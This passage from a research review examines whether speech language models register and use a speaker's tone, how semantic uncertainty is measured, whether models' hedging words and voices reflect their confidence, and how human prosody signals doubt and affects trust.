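Part of the remaining gain came from recognising speakers. A speaker's average pitch can't show when a turn ends, but it can help a detector if people with higher voices happen to take turns differently. To account for this, Sharon and colleagues shifted the prosodic measures in time within each utterance, which kept the speaker's usual level but removed the link to the end of the turn. After they subtracted the gain that remained with the shifted measures, prosody raised the detector's AUC by 0.091 on the raw input and by 0.0015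 at the final layer. Prosody alone reached an AUC of 0.79, so the measures carry information, but the encoder had already captured nearly all of it. Whisper and another open encoder, wav2vec2, gave similar results.

However, the encoder keeps only part of the prosody. A linear model could reconstruct about half of the variation in a typical prosodic measure from the early and middle layers, but only 20% from the last layer. The last layer seems to keep mainly the prosody that helps with recognising words and, incidentally, with finding the end of a turn. Sharon and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to emotion, and their main data are English telephone calls.

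Information about tone can also weaken inside the language model, especially when the tone is mild. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) used a text-to-speech system to record 353 tasks in neutral and mildly frustrated voices. Ten listeners classified excerpts correctly 65.3% of the time. When the wording was neutral, eight models each labelled at most 3.1% of the frustrated clips as frustrated, although seven of them detected acted anger in at least 73% of clips.

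Luo and colleagues could probe two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio. Halfway through the audio encoder, the probes told the voices apart 67% and 69% of the time, respectively, against 50% for guessing. At the answer position in the last layer, accuracy was 61% and 54%, and the 54% is indistinguishable from guessing. So "represented but underused" is only part of the explanation for mild frustration, because much of the signal disappears before the model answers. Peng and Nuchged used acted emotional recordings, and a hesitant "1869" would probably be closer to mild frustration than to acted anger.

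A speaker's tone can also affect a model that doesn't label it. One of the eight models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, had 7.7 percentage points higher accuracy on questions asked in a frustrated voice, though it almost never labelled that voice as frustrated.

### Competition from the words

Text can suppress information from the voice even when that information reaches the language model intact. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala et al., 2026) paired recordings with text that contradicted them, such as a woman's voice with a claim that the speaker was male. Across the models compared, the answer followed the text in 78% of conflicts.

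They then examined Qwen2-Audio, in which a probe could identify the speaker's gender perfectly at the language model's input. Amplifying the audio states didn't help, and at five times their normal size the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. Reducing the text's influence helped more. When Banerjee and colleagues blocked newly generated words from drawing on the false claim in layers 10 to 21, the share of open-ended answers that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking the direct link between the claim and the answer changed nothing, apparently because information from the claim had already spread to other words in the prompt. These results show how text can override a voice, but gender is a much simpler property than tone, so unused tone may not always have the same cause.

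### Training a model to use prosody

In May 2026 a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei tried to fix both the encoding of prosody and its use. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, built an encoder called WhisperPro, which outputs a transcript and a prosody vector for each text token. They took Whisper and added a second network that has to rebuild the original spectrogram from the transcript and the vectors. The training loss is

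$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The second network can't get the voice's pitch or loudness from a transcript, so the vectors have to carry that information. A simple probe's accuracy at identifying emotion rose from 33.8% with the original Whisper to 53.5%. Its accuracy at identifying pitch, sorted into ten levels, rose from 27.5% to 46.8%.

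Cui and colleagues then averaged the vectors for each utterance into one, placed it in front of the transcript, and trained a seven-billion-parameter text model on tasks such as naming the speaker's emotion, age and accent. The resulting model, TextPro-SLM, averaged 64.8% on four such tasks, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On emotion it scored 60.5%, slightly below Kimi-Audio's 61.1%.

| Version of TextPro-SLM | Average of four tasks | Emotion |
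|---|---|---|
| Full model | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| Without the reconstruction training | 53.2% | 47.3% |
| Without training on the tasks | 35.0% | 51.8% |

On average, teaching the language model to use the vector mattered more than enriching the vector, but the reverse was true for emotion. The average result fits Peng and Nuchged's suggestion that training should promote the use of prosody, while the emotion result shows that some of the problem lay in the encoder. Like Kanade's global vector, the averaged vector can't show which word the speaker hesitated on. A version that spread several vectors through the transcript did slightly better overall, but worse on emotion (57.7%).

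Cui and colleagues left out speech synthesis and scored text answers, so their work shows better recognition of a user's tone but does not test whether a model's voice responds better to that tone.

### Models that also speak

Peng and Nuchged tested understanding, and they leave open whether speech-to-speech models such as Moshi, which also generate prosody, underuse tone in the same way. They class Qwen2.5-Omni as an understanding-only model, but the full system includes a Talker, which their experiments didn't use. The Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states, so information about tone that has little effect on the text could still reach the voice.

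Some evidence suggests that training a model to produce speech changes how it uses its audio input. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2-Audio, which has a similar encoder and language model but produces only text, on recordings of the same sentences in seven styles. Probes on both encoders identified the style more than 80% of the time. When asked to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right for 53.7% of clips and Qwen2-Audio for 19.7%.

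Koduru and colleagues credit the training in speech generation. But Chroma, a third model that also generates speech, was right only 22.6% of the time, so speech generation alone can't explain the difference. None of the three models identified "confused", the style closest to doubt, in more than 6% of clips, well below the 14% expected from guessing.

Commercial voice systems can detect distress in a speaker's voice and still not act on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5-Omni, which all take in speech and reply in speech. In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller insists, while crying, that everything is fine. Each system ended the call in all five of its runs, just as it did when the caller was calm. When asked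 directly, three of the four reliably detected the distress. When instructed not to end the call on the caller's words alone, the systems mentioned the distress more often but kept the line open in only one of 20 runs. The same kind of instruction was more effective in a similar scenario with a frightened bank customer, where the systems escalated the transfer in 15 of 20 runs.

Bartelds and colleagues scored the systems' decisions, not how their voices sounded. Without access to the internal states, they couldn't tell whether information about the speaker's distress faded before the decision, as mild frustration did in MiMo-Audio, or remained available without affecting it. If a model were uncertain about its answer but its voice showed no sign of it, the same two explanations would be possible.

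## Measuring semantic uncertainty, and whether a model's words reflect it

To test whether a voice reflects a model's uncertainty, researchers have to measure that uncertainty without using the voice. They have developed several ways to do this for text models, and have used them to check whether a model's words match its confidence. Words are a useful comparison for the voice because a model can hedge in text much more easily than it can control its pitch.

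### Uncertainty about meaning, wording and voice

A speech model that answers the Suez question can be uncertain in three ways. Its probabilities may be split between 1869 and 1859, which is semantic uncertainty. They may be split between "1869" and "It opened in 1869", which mean the same thing. And even when the sentence is fixed, there are often several reasonable ways to speak it, which *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) calls the one-to-many problem. The words narrow these options but don't reduce them to one. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) found that prosody in English is only partly redundant with the text.

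It might seem that we could measure a speech model's uncertainty from the entropy of its speech tokens. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. But the entropy of speech tokens adds up all three kinds of uncertainty. If $S$ is the sequence of speech tokens, $W$ the words and $M$ the meaning, then

$$H(S) = H(M) + H(W \mid M) + H(S \mid W)$$

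as long as the tokens determine the words and the words determine the meaning, which is nearly always true for a short answer. The last term is usually by far the largest. Suppose the uncertainty about the date is 0.9 nats (the unit of entropy when we use natural logarithms) and the uncertainty about wording is 1.5. In Moshi's codec, 1.2 seconds of speech takes 120 codes. If each code adds only 0.5 nats once the words are fixed, the rendering contributes 60 nats and the total is 62.4. A model that became completely certain of the date would lower the total to 61.5, and a slightly livelier speaking style could easily cancel that change.

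### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a measure of the first term alone in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A researcher asks the model the same question several times, sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the clusters:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the probability in cluster $k$. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges.

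Suppose that six of ten answers say the canal opened in 1869, three say 1859 and one says 1896. Then

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

Suppose the model says "The canal opened in 1869" ten times, in a different tone each time (whispered, hurried, questioning and so on). All ten answers fall into one cluster with $p = 1$, so the semantic entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$, however different they sound. The highest value for ten answers is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, when no two have the same meaning.

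This example counts answers, while the standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that counting works about as well. Counting doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so in principle a researcher could apply it to a closed voice assistant by transcribing its replies.

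Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy for detecting wrong answers in 30 combinations of models and tasks. They used AUROC, which Peng and Nuchged call AUC, to measure how well the uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, while ordinary entropy over word sequences reached 0.691.

The result depends on the researcher's choice of clustering method, number of samples and sampling temperature. In one of their examples, the clustering separated answers that gave an exact date from one that gave only the year, so the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. "17 November 1869" and "1869" could cause the same problem. Ten samples can also miss a rare alternative. If the model gives 1859 a probability of 5%, that answer has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten samples. The temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.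 Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that the usual fixed temperatures produce poorly calibrated confidence, and that tuning the temperature helps considerably.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes semantic entropy, which describes the question, from confidence, which describes a particular answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the model gives, but the model's confidence is 0.6 in 1869 and 0.1 in 1896. A voice that reflected confidence would therefore sound more doubtful saying "1896" than "1869".

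### Other measures, and the errors they miss

The alternative that needs the least compute is the probability of the tokens in the answer, which requires only one run. It works well if each answer can be expressed in only one way, as when the model chooses option A or B. In free text, it mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out. Even if all of a model's likely answers give the same date, the first token of its answer might have a low probability only because the sentence could have started differently.

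In another method, P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" is the confidence score. This score depends on how well the model can judge its own answers and on how the researcher phrases the question. Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.698 for P(True), though it seemed to improve in larger models.

A researcher can also train a probe on the model's hidden states. Some probes predict whether the answer will be correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains them to predict semantic entropy, which loses some accuracy but saves users from generating ten answers each time. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of probe with sampling on the text model Llama 3.1. On a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy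 calculated from sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting false answers, and the probe had 0.67. On two other sets, the probe's AUROC was lower by 0.11 and 0.01.

Probes may also fail on unfamiliar material. The correctness probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, and *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes didn't consistently keep their calibration gains on new kinds of task. For speech, though, unlike the other methods, a probe can show whether the hidden states that a reply model passes to a voice model contain information about uncertainty.

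None of these methods reliably catches a confident, consistent error. If a model learned from bad sources that the canal opened in 1859, it might give that answer ten times out of ten. Its semantic entropy would be zero, its token probabilities would be high, and it would probably judge the answer true. A probe trained on correctness might detect the mistake, but only if the hidden state resembled those behind errors in the probe's training data. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, and they don't expect it to catch mistakes the model learned from its data.

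Semantic entropy can also be zero when a model has no answer and says so. Ji and colleagues found that it was low for questions the model consistently declined, since ten versions of "I don't know" all mean the same thing.

### Uncertainty in models that take in audio

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, made the first systematic comparison of these methods in models that answer questions about audio. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Audio Flamingo 3. The models received speech, music or other sounds and answered in text, mostly by choosing from a short list of options. For each question, Kuan and colleagues generated one answer at a low temperature to check whether it was right, then ten more at a higher temperature to measure uncertainty.

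They compared predictive entropy, normalised entropy, semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy and P(True). Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers, and normalised entropy divides this by the number of tokens. Semantic entropy weights its clusters by probability, while the discrete version counts how many of the ten answers gave each option.

Four of the benchmarks test general understanding and reasoning about audio. The other two test whether a model reports sounds that aren't there and whether it recognises questions that can't be answered from the audio. The table gives the average AUROC over all model-benchmark pairs in each group, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

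| Measure | General benchmarks (12 combinations) | Missing sounds and unanswerable questions (6 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 (0.67–0.84) | 0.76 (0.71–0.83) |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.75 (0.70–0.82) |
| P(True) | 0.74 (0.61–0.82) | 0.65 (0.44–0.89) |
| Normalised entropy | 0.64 (0.58–0.73) | 0.73 (0.62–0.81) |
| Predictive entropy | 0.62 (0.54–0.72) | 0.71 (0.55–0.81) |

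The semantic measures worked well on both groups of benchmarks. P(True) was almost as good on the general benchmarks but erratic on the others. For Audio Flamingo 3, P(True) scored 0.89 on unanswerable questions but 0.44, worse than guessing, on sounds that weren't there.

A later study, *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026), qualifies both the poor results for token probabilities and the 0.89 figure. It tested four models on five benchmarks. When the models had to begin their answer with the letter of an option, the probability of that first token gave an average AUROC of 0.740, while discrete semantic entropy from ten samples gave 0.708. This doesn't really contradict Kuan and colleagues, because their token measures covered the whole answer and so included uncertainty about wording, which doesn't arise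 with a single letter.

Grace and Wang also found that Audio Flamingo 3 rarely picked the fifth option even when it was correct. The benchmark of unanswerable questions always lists "can't be answered" fifth, so the position of the right answer may partly explain the model's 18% accuracy in the earlier study. That possibility makes the high score for P(True) hard to interpret.

They then removed the options, which brings the test closer to a spoken conversation. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.697, and the entropy of the most uncertain token in the answer had an AUROC of 0.694. When they instead removed the audio and kept the question and options, the models became more uncertain, but the AUROC fell by about 0.10. The uncertainty scores therefore depend on the audio as well as on what the model could guess from the text.

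One of Grace and Wang's experiments suggests that a model may not be able to use a measure of its own uncertainty. They gave each model its previous answers and uncertainty scores, and asked it to revise the answers. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and fell further when the models reasoned first. Peng and Nuchged similarly found information about tone that went unused, but Grace and Wang supplied the scores as numbers in a prompt, a format the models had probably rarely seen.

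The experiments show that Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker, whose hidden states reach the Talker, can produce a usable signal of uncertainty, at least in its output probabilities and in how much its answers vary, though neither study measured speech output.

### Matching the model's confidence and matching the facts

When a model says "It was probably 1869", the word "probably" may match the model's own confidence, which researchers call faithful calibration. It may also match how often such answers are correct, which is factual calibration.

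The two can conflict. A model that gives the same wrong date, 1859, in every sample and says "It was 1859" is faithful, because it sounds as certain as its samples are consistent. If it said "It might have been 1859", its words would suit the facts better but would no longer reflect its own confidence. Coupling between delivery and semantic uncertainty is faithfulness in this sense, so a voice could have it and still sound certain about false dates.

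Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithful calibration in 16 text models on ten datasets. For each statement $A_n$ in a response, they estimated the model's confidence from how many of 20 further responses agreed with it. Another language model then rated how decisive the statement sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a response with $N$ statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n) \right|$$

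If a model has a confidence of 0.6 in the answer "1869" and says "1869" without hedging, its decisiveness is 1 and its score is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. If it says "probably 1869" and the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.6, it gets the full score of 1.

To compare models fairly, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over equally spaced levels of confidence. A model that always sounds completely certain then scores about 0.5, because its score at each level equals its confidence. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models they tested scored close to this, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54, and many hardly hedged at all. With the best of five simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

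*MetaFaith* also proposes a remedy of the same name, a set of system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own confidence and give examples of hedging. On one dataset, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Versions without the description of self-awareness reached 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the gain came from the hedging examples and other instructions. Human annotators preferred responses written with the *MetaFaith* prompts 83% of the time.

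Another prompt allowed models to signal uncertainty with filler words, as people do in speech. It raised the average score of each of the five models by between 0.02 and 0.08. However, the fillers were written, and the decisiveness rating was for text.

The same study shows that improving factual calibration can reduce faithfulness. Liu and colleagues combined three established calibration methods with a simple instruction to express uncertainty. One method, which weights tokens by their relevance, cut faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. Another, which has the model list facts and reflect on them, cut them to 0.17–0.29. The third, adjusting the temperature, did much less harm and sometimes helped.

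### Do hedging words have stable meanings?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, it averages the model's confidence in all the sentences containing it, then uses these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences.

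Within a dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the averages for each phrase came from a different dataset. The averages for different phrases were also similar, so a model's choice of "I think" over "it is likely" was a weak indicator of its confidence.

The ranking of phrases looked more stable, but in most of these models that was largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88 with that category included and 0.27 without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though for one small model it didn't fall at all. In most of these models, then, only the difference between hedging and not hedging is reliable.

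Models' unprompted hedges are also weak indicators of whether their answers are correct. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to train a small model that converts hedging language into confidence scores. On a hard set of factual questions, GPT-5's unprompted hedges separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. An instruction to hedge when unsure raised this only to 0.53, but the same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.62 to 0.82. Several models therefore seem able to express uncertainty that they don't express by default. Tao and colleagues note that people also signal confidence through intonation and hesitation, which word-based measures leave out.

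### Separate representations of doubt and of expressing it

Ji and colleagues looked for the source of this mismatch inside three text models. They built a steering direction from the difference between questions a model answered with many hedges and questions it answered firmly. Adding this direction made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made the model hedge less. A direction built from one dataset also worked on two others.

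The amount of hedging was only loosely related to semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1, the correlation averaged 0.34 over three datasets and was as low as 0.05 on one of them. Ji and colleagues then steered the model so that its hedging followed its semantic entropy more closely. The average correlation rose to 0.55, and the share of answers that were both confident and false fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. But the model also refused more questions, 27.9% instead of 19.1%, and its share of correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

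*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) studies a simpler kind of uncertainty in the text model Qwen3-4B. Its stories describe, for example, a pencil in one of three boxes. If the story rules out only one box, the model should say that the pencil "might" be in either of the other two. How uncertain the model appeared in such cases depended heavily on the answer format. It wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a number from 1 to 5.

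They then decomposed the activity of the middle layers into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Certainty had no features of its own and seemed to be the default, while uncertainty depended on a small group of features that overrode this default. Suppressing 20 of these features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, and boosting them corrected 32 of 34 errors in words. But a slightly stronger boost to the same features corrected only one of 241 errors in the numerical scores. Even within text, a change that controls one way of expressing doubt may barely affect another, so we can't assume that a direction that controls hedging words would also make a voice sound hesitant.

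### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Instead of steering, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the model finished its reasoning and then stated a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. Its reward was $2p - p^2$ if the answer was correct and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the true chance of being correct is $q$, the expected reward is

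$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. If the model is right about 1869 with a probability of 40%, stating 0.4 earns 0.16 on average, while claiming complete certainty loses 0.2. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 34.5% to 35.8%. The internal changes were modest, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a sense of confidence that the model already had but didn't express well.

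In the other experiment, the model learned to write a marker meaning "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it, so including the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being correct is below about 57%. Over six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a final answer in the required form also rose, from 59% to almost 100%.

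Both rewards depend on whether the answer is correct, so they train the model in factual calibration. This training can draw on the model's internal confidence, but it doesn't test whether the stated number matches the spread of the model's own answers. Guo and colleagues used the marker as a cue to look up more information. In a two-part voice system, the marker could also serve as a written instruction to speak more tentatively.

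## How human voices carry confidence, and how listeners respond

To judge whether a model's voice expresses doubt, researchers need to know what doubt sounds like in people. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists the usual signs: a longer delay before answering, more pauses, slower speech, rising pitch at the end, a quieter or less steady voice, and more varied pitch. It also distinguishes uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluencies such as "um", which are events in the speech. People can be unsure without saying "um", and they also say it for other reasons, such as to stop someone from interrupting.

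### Answering general-knowledge questions

The classic experiments closely resemble the Suez Canal example. Smith and Clark (1993) found that when people answered questions, their filled pauses ("um" and "uh") and prosody reflected how sure they felt that they knew the answer. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played people's spontaneous replies to a new group of listeners, who rated how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Rising pitch and longer delays lowered the ratings.

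When the speaker gave no answer, a delay had the opposite effect. Someone who thinks for five seconds before saying "I don't know" seems to have come closer to remembering than someone who gives up at once. Brennan and Williams also edited the recordings to change only the delay, and the ratings shifted in the same two directions. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" strengthened both effects. Because the effect of a pause depends on the reply that follows, a voice assistant that paused whenever it was unsure would sound less knowledgeable when it gave an answer such as "1869" and more knowledgeable when it declined to answer.

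These speakers were talking to someone, so they may have hesitated partly for the listener's benefit. Listeners do affect hesitation, since people produce fewer disfluencies when they can see the person they are talking to, according to earlier research cited in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (2025).

### Feeling sure and being right

Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, recorded people speaking without an audience. Forty participants each sat alone in front of a screen, where a two-syllable nonsense word such as "bazin" appeared for 16 milliseconds. A pattern of symbols masked the word 16 to 116 milliseconds after it first appeared, and the sooner the mask came, the harder the word was to see. Participants then saw the word beside a similar one, such as "bizan", and said aloud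 which had appeared. Afterward, they rated how well they had seen the word and how confident they were, each from 1 to 4. With 256 trials per person, the experiment produced 9,033 usable recordings.

People are usually more confident when they are right, so a simple comparison of confident and doubtful answers can't show which of the two affects the voice. Goupil and Aucouturier therefore put both into one regression, along with the gap before the mask:

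$$\text{feature} = \beta_1\,\text{gap} + \beta_2\,\text{correct} + \beta_3\,\text{confidence} + \dots$$

The feature is the duration, loudness or pitch of the spoken word, relative to the same person's other recordings of that word. The dots stand for interactions and for differences between speakers and words. $\beta_3$ measures how the voice changes with confidence when correctness and visibility are held constant.

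| Feature of the voice | Effect of being correct | Effect of each step in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.007 (not significant) | 0.035 |
| Loudness | 0.07 | 0.013 (not significant) |
| Pitch, segments 5 to 11 of 20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Pitch, segments 16 to 20 | 0.005 (not significant) | −0.03 |

The effects, measured in standard deviations, were all small. Pitch at the end of the word was about 0.09 standard deviations lower at the highest confidence level than at the lowest, three steps away. Confident answers rose and then fell in pitch, while doubtful ones fell and then rose. Pitch reflected both confidence and accuracy in the first half of the word, but only confidence at the end.

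Goupil and Aucouturier conclude that loudness reflects accuracy, not confidence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the final fall in pitch. A three-step rise in confidence would add 0.039 to loudness, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be as large as the 0.07 found for accuracy.

In the simple comparison without the regression, confident answers were louder ($d = 0.34$) and longer ($d = 0.37$), while average pitch hardly differed ($d = 0.1$). Here $d$ is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied among the 40 speakers. It measures how consistent the change was across speakers, and even a consistent change might be too small for a listener to notice in a single word.

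Goupil and Aucouturier also tested how well a classifier could detect confidence and accuracy from one spoken word. They balanced the recordings so that neither predicted the other. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where chance is about 50%, the classifier scored 56.3% for confidence and 54.5% for accuracy. Its score for accuracy rose to 60.2% on answers speakers gave with full confidence. The voice therefore contained a little information about errors that the speakers hadn't reported and may not have noticed.

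A more recent experiment used a memory task, which is closer to recalling a date. In *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025), people studied faces and later picked them out by saying "Number One", "Number Two" and so on. Correct answers started sooner and were louder, higher in pitch and faster. Speaking rate and starting time predicted accuracy even after the analysis accounted for the speakers' own confidence ratings.

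Correct answers were louder in both experiments, but the timing results differed. Most earlier research also links confidence with faster speech, whereas Goupil and Aucouturier's confident speakers took longer over each word. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that the time pressure in their task may explain this. Speaking rate alone is therefore a poor sign of confidence, in people or in models, unless the researcher knows how it varies with confidence in that task.

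### What a machine's voice could track

A study of a speech model has to make the same separation. Suppose a model's pitch falls at the end of correct dates and rises at the end of wrong ones. Models tend to be more certain when they are right, so the pitch might reflect the model's semantic uncertainty. But it could also reflect something else that goes with correct answers, such as how common the question is.

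The useful cases are those in which the model's certainty doesn't match its accuracy, such as when it gives the same wrong date every time, or gives the right date although its samples are split. A voice coupled to the model's uncertainty would sound firm about the wrong date and doubtful about the right one, while a voice that tracked accuracy would do the reverse. Listeners would find the voice that tracked accuracy more useful, but it would require some internal sign of the error that didn't show up in the spread of the answers.

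The comparison with people is inexact because Goupil and Aucouturier measured confidence by asking people how confident they were, and a model's stated confidence can differ from how much its answers vary. An experiment on a model would need to measure both, along with whether the answer was correct, and compare recordings of the same words.

If a model's voice reflected its confidence only as strongly as these speakers' voices did, such an experiment would probably miss the effect with 50 clips.

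### Where in a sentence doubt is heard

In *Prosodic manifestations of confidence and uncertainty in spoken language*, Pon-Barry (2008) recorded people speaking with varying certainty and found signs of doubt both in the word or phrase that caused it and in the words around it. For example, a speaker who is unsure of the year in "The canal opened in 1869" might start to slow down at "opened in". Measuring only "1869" would miss some of the hesitation, and averaging over the whole sentence would dilute it.

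Pon-Barry and Shieber (2009), in *Identifying uncertain words within an utterance via prosodic features*, tried to identify which word made an utterance sound uncertain. They trained models to predict certainty from the prosody of parts of the utterance, then compared the predictions when the word treated as the source of doubt was the real source and when it was a control word. A similar comparison could show whether a speech model's hesitation is concentrated on one detail, such as a date, or spread over the whole answer, as it would be if the model were copying a hesitant recording.

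Doubt about the year can affect earlier words only if it exists before the speaker reaches the year. People often plan ahead, and a voice model that receives finished text can too. Moshi generates its words and sound at almost the same time, so it could slow down on "opened in" only if its internal state already reflected that the year would be hard to choose.

### Which cues make a synthetic voice sound unsure

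Synthetic speech lets researchers change one cue at a time. Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, in *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), used a text-to-speech system that could produce natural-sounding fillers because it was trained on one Irish speaker's unscripted monologues. They wrote eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", and generated each with no filler, with "uh" at the start and with "uh" in the middle. They produced each version at three average pitches (107, 122 and 147 Hz) and three speaking rates (3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 syllables a second), making 216 clips. The analysis covered 34 listeners, who rated each clip from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

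Fast, low-pitched speech without a filler sounded most confident, and slow, high-pitched speech with "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. The effects mostly added up, although the difference between low and medium pitch mattered only when there was no filler. Fillers had the largest effect, with an F value of 598, compared with 99 for pitch and 52 for speaking rate. (A large F means the ratings differed between conditions by much more than chance would explain.) But this ranking depends on how much each cue varied. The highest pitch was more than a third above the lowest, while the fastest speech was only 19% faster than the slowest. Kirkland and colleagues also controlled only the average pitch, so some high-pitched clips may have sounded unsure because their pitch rose at the end.

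A filler is also close to being a word, since a reply model can write "uh" in its text and a voice model that reads it aloud adds nothing of its own. Pitch and speaking rate would be better evidence that the delivery itself conveys doubt, but in this experiment they changed listeners' impressions much less.

A voice can also sound confident without resembling the voice of someone who feels confident. Kirkland's listeners associated low pitch with confidence, but Goupil and Aucouturier's speakers had the same average pitch whether they felt sure or not. People in the memory experiment spoke at a higher pitch when they were right. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that average pitch may be easier to change on purpose than intonation, so people who are acting confident or trying to persuade someone may rely on it. A speech model trained on actors' "confident" and "doubtful" recordings could therefore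 learn a stereotype that differs from how people speak when they are really unsure.

### Does a confident tone earn trust?

*Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen, Pell and Jiang, 2025) varied the tone of voice while keeping the words the same. Eight people read ten factual statements in Chinese, once confidently and once doubtfully, and a commercial Huawei system generated matching clips in clones of their voices. Forty listeners rated all 320 clips on 16 seven-point scales, including how confident and how trustworthy the speaker sounded.

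Voices that sounded more confident seemed more trustworthy. For each standard deviation increase in perceived confidence, trustworthiness rose by 0.97 points for the human voices and 1.05 for the cloned voices. The difference between human and cloned voices was larger for friendliness, which rose by 0.21 points for the human voices and 0.56 for the clones. Listeners still rated the human voices more trustworthy overall.

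Chen and colleagues describe these figures as effects of confident prosody, but their regression used listeners' ratings of confidence instead of the tone the speakers were told to use. Each listener rated the same clip for both confidence and trust, so a generally pleasant voice might have scored well on both. The slopes therefore probably overstate how much a change of tone would increase trust.

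Hesitation doesn't always make an artificial voice seem less competent. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had people play an online game in which they and a speech agent took turns describing objects for the other to find. For about half the participants, the agent began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Participants rated the agent's competence and dependability before and after the game. The ratings fell for the fluent agent but stayed about the same for the hesitant one.

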